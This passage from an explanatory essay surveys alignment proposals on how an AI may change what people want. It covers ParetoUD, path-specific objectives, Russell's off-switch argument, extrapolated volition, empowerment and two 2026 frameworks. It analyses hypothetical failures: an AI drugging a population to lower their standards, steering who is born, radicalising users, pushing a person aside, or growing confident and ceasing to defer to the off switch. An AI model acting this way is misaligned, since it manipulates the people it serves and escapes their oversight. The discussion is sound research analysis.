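| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD is their own attempt to avoid favoring one version of the person over another. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which means every version of the person must find the AI's policy at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one for which no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

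In Bob's case, the only acceptable option is for the AI to do nothing, because natural Bob objects to any attempt to influence him, no matter how much influenced Bob enjoys it. For the same reason, Diana's AI trainer can never nudge her to get off the couch.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. This is because, when the versions of a person disagree, an objective that counts only some versions' preferences can harm the others, and under one that gives every version a veto, the AI can rarely act. The researchers do not prove that no better notion exists, and they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

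All eight notions concern people who already exist and give no guidance on who should exist. An AI could follow any of them for everyone alive and still arrange for only placid children to be born, unless the living objected.

### No credit for effects on preferences

A designer can let an AI change people while removing its reason to do so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, set out a general method:

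1. The designers divide the world into a *delicate* part and the rest. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's preferences are.
2. They estimate how the delicate part would develop under some default behaviour. They can simulate a trusted policy, assume a known trend or simply suppose that nothing changes.
3. When they score an action, they count its effects on everything else but calculate the reward as if the delicate part had followed the default.
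4. They train the AI to maximise this score.

In their toy example, an AI is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the AI can push the person into a river. An ordinary maximiser would push the person in. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the AI scores the short way as though the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the AI will take the short way, because it is allowed to benefit from a change it had no incentive to cause.

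The method deals fairly well with deliberate alteration. If the standards by which people judge their lives are delicate, the AI scores the drugged town as though people still had their old standards, so it doesn't count any part of the rise from 0.80 to 0.97 that came from lower standards. The AI would also get no credit for an antidepressant that worked by changing how patients judge their lives. Many drugs change feelings and standards at once, so the designers would have to decide how much of the improvement to count.

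They would also need a good simulation, because the score combines the state of the world after one action with the preferences people would have had after a different action. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure that combination without further assumptions.

An AI with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on simulated recommender systems, in a setting where users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. It slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. They say the method is safe only in *stable* systems, where side effects are unlikely to do harm. If the articles a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them, an AI that only looks for interesting articles will still do that harm.

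The method does less to prevent replacement. In the simulation, users who get good recommendations visit more often, so a recommender can gain by building up an audience of predictable people. The researchers deliberately allowed this because they consider it fine for a service to earn loyalty by being good, and the method made no appreciable difference to it.

Designers who feared replacement could declare the makeup of the population delicate as well. But if that included who is alive, the AI would get no credit for saving anyone's life. To avoid that, they would have to make births delicate but not deaths, and then decide how to handle fertility treatment.

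### An AI that is unsure what people want

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes an AI whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats people's behaviour as evidence about them, so it has a reason to ask questions and to let people stop it.

Suppose the AI is considering a plan that is worth +10 to the people affected if they would like it and −10 if they would not, and it thinks there is a 70% chance that they would. Its options compare as follows:

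- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the plan and lets people switch it off, they allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Waiting for permission is worth 3 points more than acting, so the AI's goal gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone, even without a separate rule about obedience. An AI that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by waiting.

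The benefit of asking therefore shrinks as the AI learns. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so the AI will not ask if the burden of asking exceeds 0.1. That is harmless if the AI has learned what people really want, but if its initial assumptions rule out the truth, it can become confident in a mistake and stop asking.

Whether this prevents alteration depends on which preferences the AI is uncertain about. If they are the preferences people have now, drugging people would destroy the AI's best evidence of them, so it has good reason to describe the drug and ask first. But an AI that served only those preferences would lock them in. If the goal is instead to satisfy whatever preferences people have at the time, the drug makes those preferences easier to satisfy and predict, and people who have taken it won't try to switch the AI off.

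The same choice arises with replacement. An AI that serves the people now alive, and is unsure whether they want placid successors, should ask them, and they would probably say no. An AI that serves whoever exists can be quite sure that simplified people will be easy to please, even if it is unsure about ordinary people. Uncertainty makes an AI more careful when its designers have posed the question well, but they still have to decide whose preferences count.

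### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on people's *extrapolated volition*, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought longer, were more like the people they wished to be and had more contact with others who were developing too. The AI would work out these wishes from a model of each living person, then act where they largely agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

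The proposal addresses several of the earlier problems. If the extrapolation starts from people as they were before the AI acted, the AI cannot improve its score by drugging them. People also aren't stuck with their first wishes, since Charlie's extrapolated self could see that his habits of thought were harming him. Any decision about successors also starts from present people, so new people who are easy to please cannot outvote them.

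The outcome then depends on what the extrapolated people conclude, and they might conclude that the hedonists were right. In that case, anyone who trusts the process should accept the drugged water, but a person who suspects that the AI has extrapolated badly has no obvious way to check, because people as they are have not done the thinking. The order in which a person meets new arguments might also change what they conclude, and there is no agreed way to choose the order. A mistake in the extrapolation would in effect alter the person inside the AI's model, and the real person's future would follow from that altered version.

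Carroll and colleagues class extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, since the designers decide which idealised version of a person has authority. People may also never be able to become the version of themselves they aspire to. An AI that served that version could give them a life that suits their ideal selves but not their real ones, as happened to the poet. Letting people as they are now reject the result would reduce this danger, but they might then reject the very things they would have come to value.

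### Keeping people's options open

Cannell's proposal avoids the question of what people want. He would have an AI maximise human *empowerment*, roughly people's ability to bring about whatever they might come to want. Researchers often measure empowerment by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result, this is

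E = log₂(number of different outcomes the person can choose between)

Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, while a prisoner whose actions all lead to the same outcome has 0 bits.

Cannell starts from the observation that almost any capable agent, whatever its final goal, first seeks survival, resources and freedom to act. He reasons that if people's goals are unknown, the best stand-in is whatever serves nearly all of them. The AI could then treat a person as a sealed box that chooses actions, without needing a detailed model of human values. It would protect people's lives, because dead people can't choose actions. He considers empowerment about as hard to exploit as any measure could be. Another participant in the discussion doubted that it would still work when a powerful AI searched for extreme solutions.

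This measure of people's power gives an AI no reason to lower their standards, because it doesn't count satisfaction. A drug that dulled people's ability to act would reduce their score, which is an advantage over every measure of contentment. But the AI has an incentive to make people more capable and less willing to settle down, because marriage, children and promises to friends all close off options. People mostly want power so that they can eventually give some of it up for something else they value, and an AI that maximised power for ever would discourage them from doing so.

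Counting outcomes also gives trivial choices the same weight as important ones. A person shut in a room with a machine that can display any of 1,048,576 wallpaper patterns scores 20 bits by this measure. Designers could count only the outcomes that matter, but they would then need the knowledge of people's values that Cannell hoped to do without.

An empowerment objective does not by itself prevent replacement. An AI that maximised the total empowerment of whoever existed would favour the beings that gave the most bits per unit of resources, and small simulated people with wallpaper machines would probably score higher than ordinary humans. Cannell's point about death protects only people whose deaths would lower the total by more than their successors would raise it. The objective would also need something like Hibbard's fixed list, which would bring the problems of keeping that list up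 to date.

### Two frameworks from 2026

Two papers from 2026 accept that AI will change what people want and ask how to manage the change. *Constructive Alignment* proposes to maximise an estimate of people's well-being within five limits:

- *Inner coherence*: the AI should not set people's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values against one another.
- *Reflective endorsement*: people should approve of what happened when they look back on it.
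- *Bounded influence*: the AI should not shift preferences too far or too fast.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make people's factual errors worse.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less it knows about what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

The drug in the water would satisfy more of these limits than one might expect. Placid people have fewer inner conflicts, and they need not believe anything false. The proposal measures endorsement by the preferences people have at the end, so drugged people endorse the drug. Empowerment applies mainly while the AI is unsure what people want, and it is easy to tell what drugged people want. That leaves bounded influence as the main safeguard, and somebody has to set the cap.

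The limits also apply to one person's preferences as they develop. The paper calls settings with many people harder and leaves them for later work. It sets no limit on who comes into existence.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a framework and reports no experiments. It does not specify how to represent preferences, how to measure the distance between them, how large the caps should be or what the AI's influence should be compared with. It says that the framework is not a complete solution.

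*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, from Google DeepMind, goes further into the mathematics of lock-in. Each person in its model has a set of values V and a personal AI with an estimate M of those values. The world also changes, and E stands for the values that would suit it best at the time. People learn from the world at a rate w, the AI updates its estimate at a rate λ, and the AI pulls its user back towards that estimate with a strength α. If E moves at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind it by

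lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, a person the AI doesn't influence (α = 0) lags by 0.04. An α of 0.1 doubles the lag to 0.08, and an α of 0.5 raises it to 0.24. If the AI learns five times as fast, the lag at α = 0.5 falls to 0.08. The AI in this model holds people back because it acts on an out-of-date picture of them, even though it isn't trying to change anyone.

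The simulations also included sudden changes in the world. People under weak influence recovered quickly, while those under strong influence stayed badly adapted and kept using their AIs, because user and AI still agreed with each other. In a version of the model where institutions follow people's values, this lag slowed the whole society down.

The paper proposes an AI that influences its user less when the user falls behind and updates its picture of the user faster. This worked in simulation but hasn't been tried with real users. It also requires the AI to know how far the user is from E. The programmers could supply E in the simulation, but a real AI would need another way to tell which values suit the times. The model also counts people as well off when their values fit their surroundings, so if an AI had built a world of small rooms and plain food, placid people living there would count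 as well off.
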